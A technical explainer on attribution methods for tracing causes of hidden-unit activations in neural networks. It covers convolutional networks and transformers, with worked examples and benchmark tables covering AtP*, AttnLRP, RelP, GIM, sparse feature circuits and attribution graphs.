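A skip connection also makes part of a score more reliable. Suppose that the small network had one from $a_1$ to the sum that feeds $u$:

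$$u = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5h_3 + a_1) = 2.5$$

The gradient for $a_1$ rises from 1.5 to 2.5, which predicts that $u$ will fall by 5 when $a_1$ is set to zero, but it falls by only 2. The error is still 3, as it was without the skip connection, because the prediction is exact for the direct path. The relative error should be smaller when more of an earlier unit's influence passes through skip connections.

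A unit's top-ranked cause can be uninformative because it may be the same channel one block earlier, whose own top-ranked cause is the same channel a block before that. Scoring the skip connection and the rest of the block separately shows where the value first entered the channel.

Skip connections affect the other methods too. The block design that Balduzzi and colleagues analyse has no ReLU on the direct path, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation can pass negative signals down it and lose less of the inhibition. The original ResNets have a ReLU after each addition, which removes this benefit. In LRP, the addition can inflate the relevance when its two inputs nearly cancel. If the skip connection supplies 3 and the rest of the block −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and the epsilon rule multiplies the relevance by 30 for the skip connection and by −29 for the rest of the block.

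Skip connections do not make the modified rules specific to their target either. Sixt and colleagues found that the starting point hardly mattered in networks including ResNet-50, which has skip connections.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each channel using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $g$ and offset $b$:

$$y = g\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

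After training, all four numbers are fixed, so backpropagation multiplies the signal by $g/\sigma$. The model has to be in evaluation mode during the trace, because in training mode $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, and the other images in the batch would affect the scores.

LRP's result, by contrast, can depend on how the software treats the normalization layer. Suppose two earlier units contribute 5 and −1 to a convolution's sum, so $z = 4$, and the normalization has $\mu = 6$, $\sigma = 1$, $g = -1$ and $b = 0$. Then $y = 2$. If the software passes relevance through the normalization unchanged, the positive-weight rule gives all of it to the first unit, even though that unit lowers $y$ because $g$ is negative.

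Folding the normalization into the convolution before the trace corrects this. The folded layer computes the same function with a single set of weights and a bias. The contributions become −5 and 1, plus a constant of 6. The positive-weight rule now assigns the relevance to the second unit. The epsilon rule assigns −5 and 1 to the two units, which add up to −4 instead of 2 because the constant accounts for the other 6.

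In some residual networks, the normalization follows an addition, so there is no single convolution to fold it into. It then has to be treated as a separate layer, with one weight and one bias per channel.

Batch normalization also changes which units are on. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in plain networks with random weights and no batch normalization, each unit 50 layers deep was either on for every input or off for every input. When they added batch normalization, most units at that depth were on for about half the inputs. This makes better use of the units, but it is also the condition under which gradients shatter in a plain network.

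### Smooth activation functions

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ from backpropagation only in how they treat ReLUs. Many newer convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, use GELU instead, a smooth function defined as

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At $z = -1$, the output is −0.16 and the slope is −0.08. A unit with a negative input is therefore not off, and raising its input slightly lowers its output.

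This leaves the guided rule ambiguous. One could block the signal whenever $z$ or the signal is negative, or compute the true gradient at the unit's input and set negative results to zero, as Captum does for ReLUs. The two versions are identical for a ReLU, but for a GELU with $z = -1$ and a signal of −1, the first gives zero and the second gives 0.08. Anyone who reports guided scores for such a network should say which version they used. The deconvnet's rule is also unclear here, because its rationale was that a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and a GELU does.

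The gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule apply to GELU units without changes. So does the epsilon rule in the form Ancona and colleagues gave it, which uses the ratio $f(z)/z$. For GELU this ratio is $\Phi(z)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, so the rule avoids the very large ratios that made it fail with sigmoid units.

### The same methods on three architectures

Muzellec and colleagues ran the same attribution methods on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer (ViT), using 1,280 ImageNet images. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, for pixel-level explanations of the predicted class. RISE covers random parts of the image and measures how the output changes, so it doesn't use a backward pass.

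| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The scores are lower on the two newer architectures even for RISE, so much of the drop probably comes from how those networks respond to missing pixels. The ranking of methods within each column is more informative. Guided backpropagation is the best of the five backward methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on the other two architectures.

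GELU is an obvious possible cause, since both ConvNeXt and ViT use it, but these networks also differ from ResNet-50 in their normalization and in how they shrink the image. Muzellec and colleagues did not change one component at a time, so their results can't show which difference is responsible. Until someone tests the components separately, good results on ResNets give little reason to trust a method on a newer network.

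### Failures and remedies by component

Several of the remedies below follow from the arithmetic of the layers, but nobody has tested them on rankings of the earlier units that contribute to a hidden unit's activation.

| Component | Method affected | Failure | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pooling | Deconvnet | Same ranking for every image that activates the target | Use the gradient, or guided backpropagation if inhibition doesn't matter |
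| Max-pooling | Gradient, gradient times activation | Overstates the effect of removing the largest unit in a region | Ablate the top-ranked units |
| Stride | All methods based on gradients | Checkerboard pattern across positions | Add up scores by channel; smooth only to find regions |
| Depth | Gradient | Ranking may change between similar inputs | Keep traces short, or average over noisy copies |
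| Skip connections | Gradient, epsilon rule | Same channel dominates the ranking; relevance can grow very large where terms cancel | Score the skip connection and the rest of the block separately |
| Batch normalization | LRP | Relevance can go to the wrong unit | Fold it into the convolution where possible |
| GELU | Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | ReLU rules don't carry over unambiguously | Use integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or the epsilon rule |

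## What changes in transformers?

Transformers differ from convolutional networks in more than their activation functions. They compute some connection strengths from the input, rescale activations in every layer and, in many recent models, multiply activations together. Each of these operations can make the gradient a poor predictor of how a later unit responds to a change in an earlier one.

All the experiments in this section explain a model's output, such as its score for the correct next word, whereas the worked examples explain a hidden unit.

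### Following the signal back from a feed-forward unit

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Li and Subramani describe the stream as a shared communication channel. The model first writes the token's embedding into it. Each attention head and feed-forward (MLP) block then reads from the stream and adds its result back.

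Let $e_t$ be the embedding at position $t$, $h_{k,t}$ the output of head $k$, and $a_{i,t}$ the activation of feed-forward unit $i$. Each unit writes to the stream along its own fixed list of numbers, $d_i$. The stream that reaches a later layer is then

$$x_t = e_t + \sum_k h_{k,t} + \sum_i a_{i,t}\,d_i$$

A target unit in that layer normalises the stream, takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinearity. Leaving out biases and the subtraction of the mean,

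$$z = \frac{w \cdot x_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad u = \text{GELU}(z)$$

where $\sigma_t$ measures the overall size of the stream. If $\sigma_t$ stayed fixed, earlier unit $i$ at the same position would contribute $a_{i,t}\,(w \cdot d_i)/\sigma_t$ to $z$. This direct path exists however many layers separate the two units.

Units at other positions can affect the target only through attention. A head at position $t$ computes a query from the stream there, and a key and a value from the stream at each position $s$ up to $t$. The head compares the query with each key to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ts}$ that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_s A_{ts}v_s$.

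A backward signal splits when it reaches an attention head. One part goes through the values to each position $s$, in proportion to the attention weight $A_{ts}$, and shows what information the head moved. The other part goes through the attention weights to the query and the keys, and shows why the head took information from those positions.

In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the feed-forward units are gated. Each unit computes two weighted sums of the same stream, $z_1$ and $z_2$, applies a nonlinearity $g$ to the first, and multiplies the result by the second, so $u = g(z_1)\,z_2$. The signal from the unit goes back through both factors.

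### Saturated attention

Suppose a head attends to two tokens, whose values would add 5 and 1 to the target's sum $z$. The tokens have scores of 8 and 0. With two tokens, the weight on the first depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8}} = 0.9997, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds_1} = p(1-p) = 0.0003$$

The softmax is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one token, so a small change in the scores makes almost no difference. But if patching a key lowers the first score from 8 to −2, the head attends mostly to the other token instead.

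| | Predicted from the gradient | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the first token's weight | −0.003 | −0.880 |
| Change in $z$ | −0.013 | −3.52 |

The gradient underestimates the effect by a factor of about 260. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies saturation as a common cause of false negatives in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate a patch's effect. A false negative is a component with a large effect that the estimate ranks low. Such errors are serious because patching the top candidates exposes false positives but never tests components far down the list.

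### Normalisation

Dividing by the size of the stream makes every number in the stream affect every other. If a stream has only two numbers, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$, their root mean square is 3.54, and dividing $x_1$ by it gives $y_1 = 0.85$. For each of three changes, the table compares the actual effect on $y_1$ with two predictions, one from the full gradient and one that treats the divisor as a constant.

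| Change | Actual effect on $y_1$ | Full gradient | Divisor held constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ set to 0 | −0.85 | −0.54 | −0.85 |
| $x_2$ set to 0 | +0.57 | +0.54 | 0 |
| $x_2$ set to −4 | 0 | +1.09 | 0 |

Holding the divisor constant gives the right answer when the replacement is about the same size as the original, as in the last row, but it misses the effect in the middle row. Kramár and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's recommendation to hold it constant for attribution patching of large parts of the stream, because the original and replacement activations usually have similar norms. In a real stream, with hundreds or thousands of numbers, removing one unit usually changes the divisor much less than it does here.

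The full gradient is also a problem if the aim is to divide up a value. Doubling the whole stream leaves $y_1$ unchanged, so the gradient times activation scores must add up to zero. In the example they are 0.54 and −0.54, while $y_1$ is 0.85. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loss relevance collapse. Holding the divisor constant gives scores of 0.85 and 0.

### Cancelling paths

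An earlier unit can affect the target directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what the layers in between write to that stream. Suppose the direct effect of a patch is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.975 = 0.025$, one twentieth of the true total.

Such near-cancellation is plausible in language models, since *The Hydra Effect* found later layers that compensate for earlier ones. The exact effect of a patch is also small in these cases, but the estimate can be so much smaller that the unit disappears from the ranking.

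### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of attribution patching and its alternatives. Their method, AtP\*, makes two repairs.

The QK fix deals with saturation at queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the layers above the softmax. For a patched query, with $A'_{ts}$ as the new weights, the estimate is

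$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_s (A'_{ts} - A_{ts})\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial A_{ts}}$$

In the two-token example, this gives $-0.88 \times 5 + 0.88 \times 1 = -3.52$, which is exact because $z$ is linear in the attention weights there. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

GradDrop deals with cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through what that layer adds to the stream. It then sums the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$. In a 12-layer version of the cancellation example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.025 each. The combined score is 0.93. This is too high, but it does put the unit on a list of candidates for patching.

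Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The target was an output, the log-probability of the correct next token. They scored either every feed-forward neuron or every query, key, value and head output, separately at each position. To compare methods, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects.

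Plain attribution patching did better than all the alternatives, including patching components in random order, in random subsets and in blocks. AtP\* improved on it. Plain attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

Most of the improvement for attention components came from the QK fix. On a prompt about which country a city is in, many of the components that attribution patching ranked too low in Pythia-12B were queries and keys that changed the attention weights considerably when patched, as expected from saturation.

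GradDrop mainly recovered a few neurons, and the evidence that cancellation had hidden them is mixed. For the three neurons that improved most, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, though two indirect paths might still have cancelled each other.

GradDrop also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They recommend full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, which is the situation of someone explaining a unit's response to one input. Over many prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and attribution patching with the QK fix for attention components.

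AtP\* includes a check for components with large effects that its ranking missed. After setting aside the top-ranked components, the user patches random subsets of the rest and calculates an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among them. The calculation assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. If the bound is large, the user has reason to keep searching.

The QK fix covers only patches made directly to queries and keys. If a feed-forward unit at an earlier position affects the target by changing a key in a saturated head, AtP\* still scores the unit using the ordinary gradient through the head's softmax, so the score stays close to zero. One could instead use the QK fix to find the keys that matter to the target, then trace back from those keys as new targets. Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

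Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP\* and compared it with attribution patching on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, again with an output as the target. AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons patched before their nonlinearity. I would not put much weight on these figures, because Zhang and Wang may have tested a different method. They say GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes, which is not the procedure in the original AtP\* paper.

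### Replacing the backward rules

AtP\* keeps the gradient and works around its failures. Two other transformer methods change the backward rules themselves, as guided backpropagation does at ReLUs, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) ext
ends LRP to attention layers, and RelP uses LRP rules to improve attribution patching.

| Component | AttnLRP | RelP, as tested |
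| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule | Same as gradient times activation |
| Normalisation | Passes relevance through unchanged | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| GELU or similar | Passes relevance through unchanged | Replaces the slope with $f(z)/z$, treated as a constant |
| Gate | Half to each factor | Half to each factor |
| Attention weights times values | Half to the weights, half to the values | Ordinary gradient |
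| Softmax | Rule based on the softmax derivative | Ordinary gradient |

For normalisation and activation functions, the two columns describe much the same rule in different terms. For example, passing relevance through a GELU unchanged is equivalent to using the ratio $f(z)/z$ as the slope.

The half-and-half rule prevents double counting. If a gated unit multiplies 3 by 2, gradient times activation gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. The rule gives each factor 3, so the total matches the unit's activation of 6. It also correctly predicts that the activation will fall by 6 if both factors drop to zero. However, the activation also falls by 6 if only one factor drops to zero, and the rule predicts a fall of only 3. The rule therefore works better for an earlier unit that feeds both factors than for a unit that feeds only one.

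### Attention in AttnLRP

AttnLRP sends relevance from a head's output to the values and the attention weights. The relevance sent to the weights continues through the softmax to the scores, and then to the queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares this with CP-LRP, an earlier method that holds the attention weights fixed and so sends relevance only through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP implementations for transformers also failed to pass relevance through the activation functions of feed-forward blocks.

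If $s_i$ is an attention score, $A_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i^A$ the relevance that has reached that weight, AttnLRP's softmax rule is

$$R_i^s = s_i\Big(R_i^A - A_i\sum_j R_j^A\Big)$$

The rule comes from multiplying the softmax derivative by its inputs, so it doesn't solve the saturation problem. In the two-token example, the head adds about 5 to the target's sum. AttnLRP sends 2.5 to the values and 2.5 to the attention weights, but the rule passes only 0.005 from the weights to the scores. The units that made the head attend to the first token therefore get almost no credit, although the head would have added much less without them.

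Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and report that it was more faithful than existing methods. A single backward pass also scores the hidden neurons. The method's software library, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, presents these scores as each neuron's importance for the model's prediction. Explaining a hidden unit instead would require starting the relevance propagation at that unit.

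### RelP's correlations with patching

RelP multiplies the change in a component's activation by an LRP coefficient, $\rho_i$, in place of the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,\rho_i$$

RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching (AtP). Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for IOI, the name-completion task. The target was an output, the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching.

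| Model | Feed-forward outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
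| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was close to zero for attribution patching and nearly perfect for RelP. RelP's correlations were lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, at 0.55 to 0.62.

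In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differed from attribution patching only in its rules for normalisation and activation functions, so normalisation, activation functions or both must account for most of the gradient's error on feed-forward outputs. Jafari and colleagues did not test the two rules separately. They also kept the ordinary gradient for the softmax, which may be why RelP helped less with attention outputs in most models.

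It is less clear how much RelP helps with single neurons. The table scores each layer's whole output, summing over all its numbers. Patching a whole output is more likely than patching one neuron to take the network outside the range where the gradient is accurate. Jafari and colleagues point to one case, GPT-2 Small's first feed-forward block, which acts as an extension of the embedding and is known to be poorly suited to linear approximation. For single neurons patched after their nonlinearity, Zhang and Wang found that plain attribution patching had a median error of only 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B, which leaves RelP less room to improve on it.

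In one test that included neurons, Jafari and colleagues used RelP and integrated gradients to find the neurons that Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The neurons found with RelP reproduced more of the model's performance than those found with integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps. Even so, reproducing half the performance took about 1,500 neurons.

RelP and EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two inputs, can also select different parts of a model. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG selected more components from the early layers. In two Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of its selections were feed-forward blocks, so it included few attention heads. RelP's selections were also more specific to the task, which counts in its favour, though the gap was small. Removing the heads and blocks RelP selected for a task lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points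 more than removing those it selected for another task. For EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 points.

### Softmax redistribution and GIM

Even exact patching can hide another effect of softmax. If a head attends to three tokens with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, its output is almost 1.

| Scores | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.997 | |
| 0, 5, 0 | 0.993 | −0.003 |
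| 5, 0, 0 | 0.993 | −0.003 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | −0.330 |

Lowering either of the first two scores alone has almost no effect, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token, which has the same value. Lowering both has 100 times the effect of lowering one. This is another form of the compensation seen with $a_1$ and $h_2$ in the small network, but inside a single head.

Joakim Edin and colleagues argue that this redistribution biases gradient methods, and proposed a method called GIM to correct it. According to Zhang and Wang, GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that reflects the compensation. For the first score in the example, the gradient is

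$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_1} = A_1(v_1 - y) = 0.498 \times (1 - 0.997) = 0.002$$

where $y$ is the head's output. The $-y$ represents what the head loses by taking weight away from the other tokens. Without it, the gradient would be 0.498, and both scores would rank as important.

That result makes sense if you're looking for all the parts that support the output. But it poorly predicts what happens when one score changes alone, which is what activation patching measures. Zhang and Wang's tests of GIM show this weakness. They scored attention heads one at a time, with the log-probability of the correct next word as the target, and GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The table shows three of those 12 tasks and the one exception. The error is for the five heads with the largest true effects, and the overlap is the share of those heads that each method also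 ranked in its top five.

| Model and task | Error: AtP | Error: GIM | Overlap: AtP | Overlap: GIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 30.6% | 77.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |

However, GIM beat attribution patching in the 20-prompt comparison on Pythia-410M that included AtP\*, lowering the error from 4.4% to 2.6% for heads and from 35.2% to 31.4% for neurons patched before their nonlinearity. These figures appear to be medians over all components, so GIM may improve estimates for the typical component while distorting those for the few that matter most.

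Zhang and Wang accept that their tests don't invalidate GIM for its intended use, finding circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour. A circuit test removes many connections at once, so in the three-token example it would penalise a method that discarded both important scores, even though removing either one alone did almost no harm. The per-head test would penalise a method for rating either one highly. For a hidden unit, GIM is therefore better suited to finding groups of earlier units that can replace one another, while attribution patching is better suited to predicting the effect of changing a single earlier unit.

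### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether the connections that a method scores highly can reproduce a model's performance on a task. It keeps the highest-scoring edges, ablates the rest, and repeats this for circuits of different sizes. It then reports two summary scores:

- CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance, so higher is better. It selects edges by signed score, which favours those that help the model give the right answer. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out edges that hold the answer back, so CPR can exceed 1.
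- CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. It selects edges by the size of the score and can include those that hold the answer back.

In 2026, Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark's official evaluation on edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and their own second-order corrections. MCQA contains multiple-choice questions, and ARC-Easy contains easier general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

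| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19, 0.035 | 1.83, 0.032 | 2.24, 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27, 0.041 | 1.64, 0.019 | 1.76, 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86, 0.086 | 1.15, 0.070 | 1.33, 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28, 0.045 | 3.29, 0.054 | 2.15, 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47, 0.071 | 1.58, 0.078 | 1.97, 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43, 0.037 | 1.60, 0.043 | 1.94, 0.017 |

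The five-step correction beat both gradient methods on both scores in five of the six settings. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all six, but a worse CMD on every Gemma-2-2B task. On those tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were better than EAP's at producing the right answer but worse at behaving like the original model.

This comparison doesn't include AtP\*, AttnLRP, RelP or GIM, so it can't show which of the transformer-specific repairs finds the best circuits. RelP's correlations don't show this either, because a method can predict the effects of individual patches well and still choose a poor circuit.

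The benchmark's targets are outputs, but the same procedure would work for a hidden unit if we kept the highest-scoring edges below the unit and recorded its activation. CMD would be the better score to adapt than CPR. A trace should explain the unit's actual activation, but a circuit that raised that activation by leaving out inhibition would still get a high CPR.

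## Does tracing between learned features work better than tracing between raw units?

A correct list of earlier units can still explain little, because a raw unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly to any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. If that neuron ranked first, a reader couldn't tell which of those things had affected the target.

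One likely reason raw neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for directions in the model's activations that each represent one concept, and trace between those learned features instead. The features are usually easier to interpret than raw neurons, but in the most direct comparison so far, traces between raw neurons could be just as compact.

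### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $v_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, this error accounted for roughly 1–15% of the variance.

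Scoring a learned feature takes almost no extra computation. By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is the dot product of the ordinary gradient for $x$ and the feature's direction. Suppose that two raw units have activations of 2.9 and 4.1, and that the target's gradients for them are 0.5 and −1. Gradient times activation gives them scores of 1.45 and −4.1. If a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5, it reconstructs the pair as (3, 4) and leaves an error of (−0.1, 0.1). The feature scores −2.5 and the error −0.15. Both sets of scores add up to −2.65, but the second attributes most of that total to one feature that inhibits the target, rather than to two units with opposite effects.

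An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, so a signal travelling between two features may still have to pass through a nonlinear MLP block. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using sparse features in place of the block's neurons. A trace can then bypass the block's nonlinearity.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat the SAE features and errors as parts of the model and score each one's effect on an output using either attribution patching or ten-step integrated gradients. Attribution patching was mostly accurate for features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

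They also score the links. For an earlier feature $u$, a later feature $d$ and an output measure $m$, the score for a link between neighbouring components is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u' - u)$$

where $u'$ is the earlier feature's value on the contrasting input. The last two factors are attribution patching with $d$ as a hidden target. The first factor converts the estimated change in $d$ into an effect on the output. Someone who only wants to explain $d$ can leave it out. For features further apart, the method subtracts the effects that pass through the components in between, so that it doesn't count them twice.

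The main test used subject-verb agreement, with the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms as the target. Marks and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to its average activation and measured faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating only a few features eliminated the performance, whereas it took ablating hundreds of neurons to do the same.

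These counts make the features look better than they should. Each error node counts as one node but contains a whole list of numbers, and removing the errors from the residual stream badly disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. The circuits that people read are also much less complete. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the interpreted circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, a figure that comes from an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does".

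### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their traces on cross-layer transcoders. A feature in layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ there and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

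The JumpReLU passes a sum on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Substituting the predictions $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model.

For a particular prompt, they then add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs back in as fixed error nodes, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. Every activation and output now matches the original model's on that prompt.

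To trace a target feature $t$, they start with $r_t$, the direction in which it reads the stream, and propagate it backwards. The backward pass treats the MLP outputs, attention patterns and divisors as constants. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes $d_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, the score for the link is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,r_t$$

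where $J_{\ell}$ carries the signal back from the target to layer $\ell$ at the source's token. This is gradient times activation with modified backward rules.

Suppose the stream has two numbers and the target reads it with $r_t = (1, 2)$. Feature $p$, at the target's token, has an activation of 2. It writes (0.5, 0.5) at one layer and (0.5, 0) at the next, and both reach the target through skip connections. Feature $q$, at an earlier token, also has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0). An attention head divides $q$'s write by a frozen divisor of 2, turns its direction into (0, −1), and moves it to the target's token with an attention weight of 0.8.

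| Source | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature $p$ | $2 \times (1.5 + 0.5)$ | 4.0 |
| Feature $q$ | $2 \times 0.8 \times (-2) \div 2$ | −1.6 |
| Token embedding | given | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | given | 2.1 |
| Target's sum | | 5.0 |

The same calculation should work for a raw feed-forward unit, with the unit's input weights in place of $r_t$. A gated unit would need two traces, one for each of its weighted sums. However, Ameisen and colleagues tested traces that start from learned features or outputs, not from raw units.

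### Why exact scores can still be wrong

The scores in the table are exact for the replacement model because, with everything else frozen, the target's sum is its sources' contributions added together. Removing $q$ raises the target's sum from 5.0 to 6.6 if the other features don't change.

That condition can fail even inside the replacement model. Each feature has its own threshold, so removing $q$ could switch on a feature between $q$ and the target, just as removing $a_1$ switched on $h_2$ in the small network. The graph omits inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in which features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. Because the suppressed features are inactive, a graph of active features alone can't explain why the model answered.

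In the original model, there are further reasons for the prediction to fail:

- The error nodes are fixed, but the real errors depend on earlier activity. If half of the 2.1 came from whatever $p$ represents, removing it would lower the target's sum by 5.05 instead of 4.
- Removing $q$ could change where the head attends, and so change everything else that the head brings to the target.
- The transcoder may reproduce an MLP block's outputs by a different mechanism, and then respond differently to a change.

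Cross-layer features make the last problem more likely. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, tracing with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Tracing with cross-layer features collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model reinforces "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph omits those steps.

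The full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues also prune it, ranking each node by its influence on the output. To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every link, scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1, and add up the products along all paths to the output. In the worked example, $p$ would have 49% of the direct influence on the target, and the errors 26%. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. When the aim is to explain a hidden feature, pruning should use influence on that feature instead. Otherwise, the graph may omit causes of the feature that matter little to the output, as Mueller's numbered-list map did.

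### How well the graphs match the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their method mainly on an 18-layer language model, and two of their measurements concern hidden activity.

| Test | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the replacement model, without error nodes or freezing, predict the same next token? | Output | Yes for about 50% of prompts |
| Does a feature's influence on a later feature predict the effect of ablating it? | Hidden features | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
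| Do perturbations have the same effect one layer later in both models? | Hidden state | Cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

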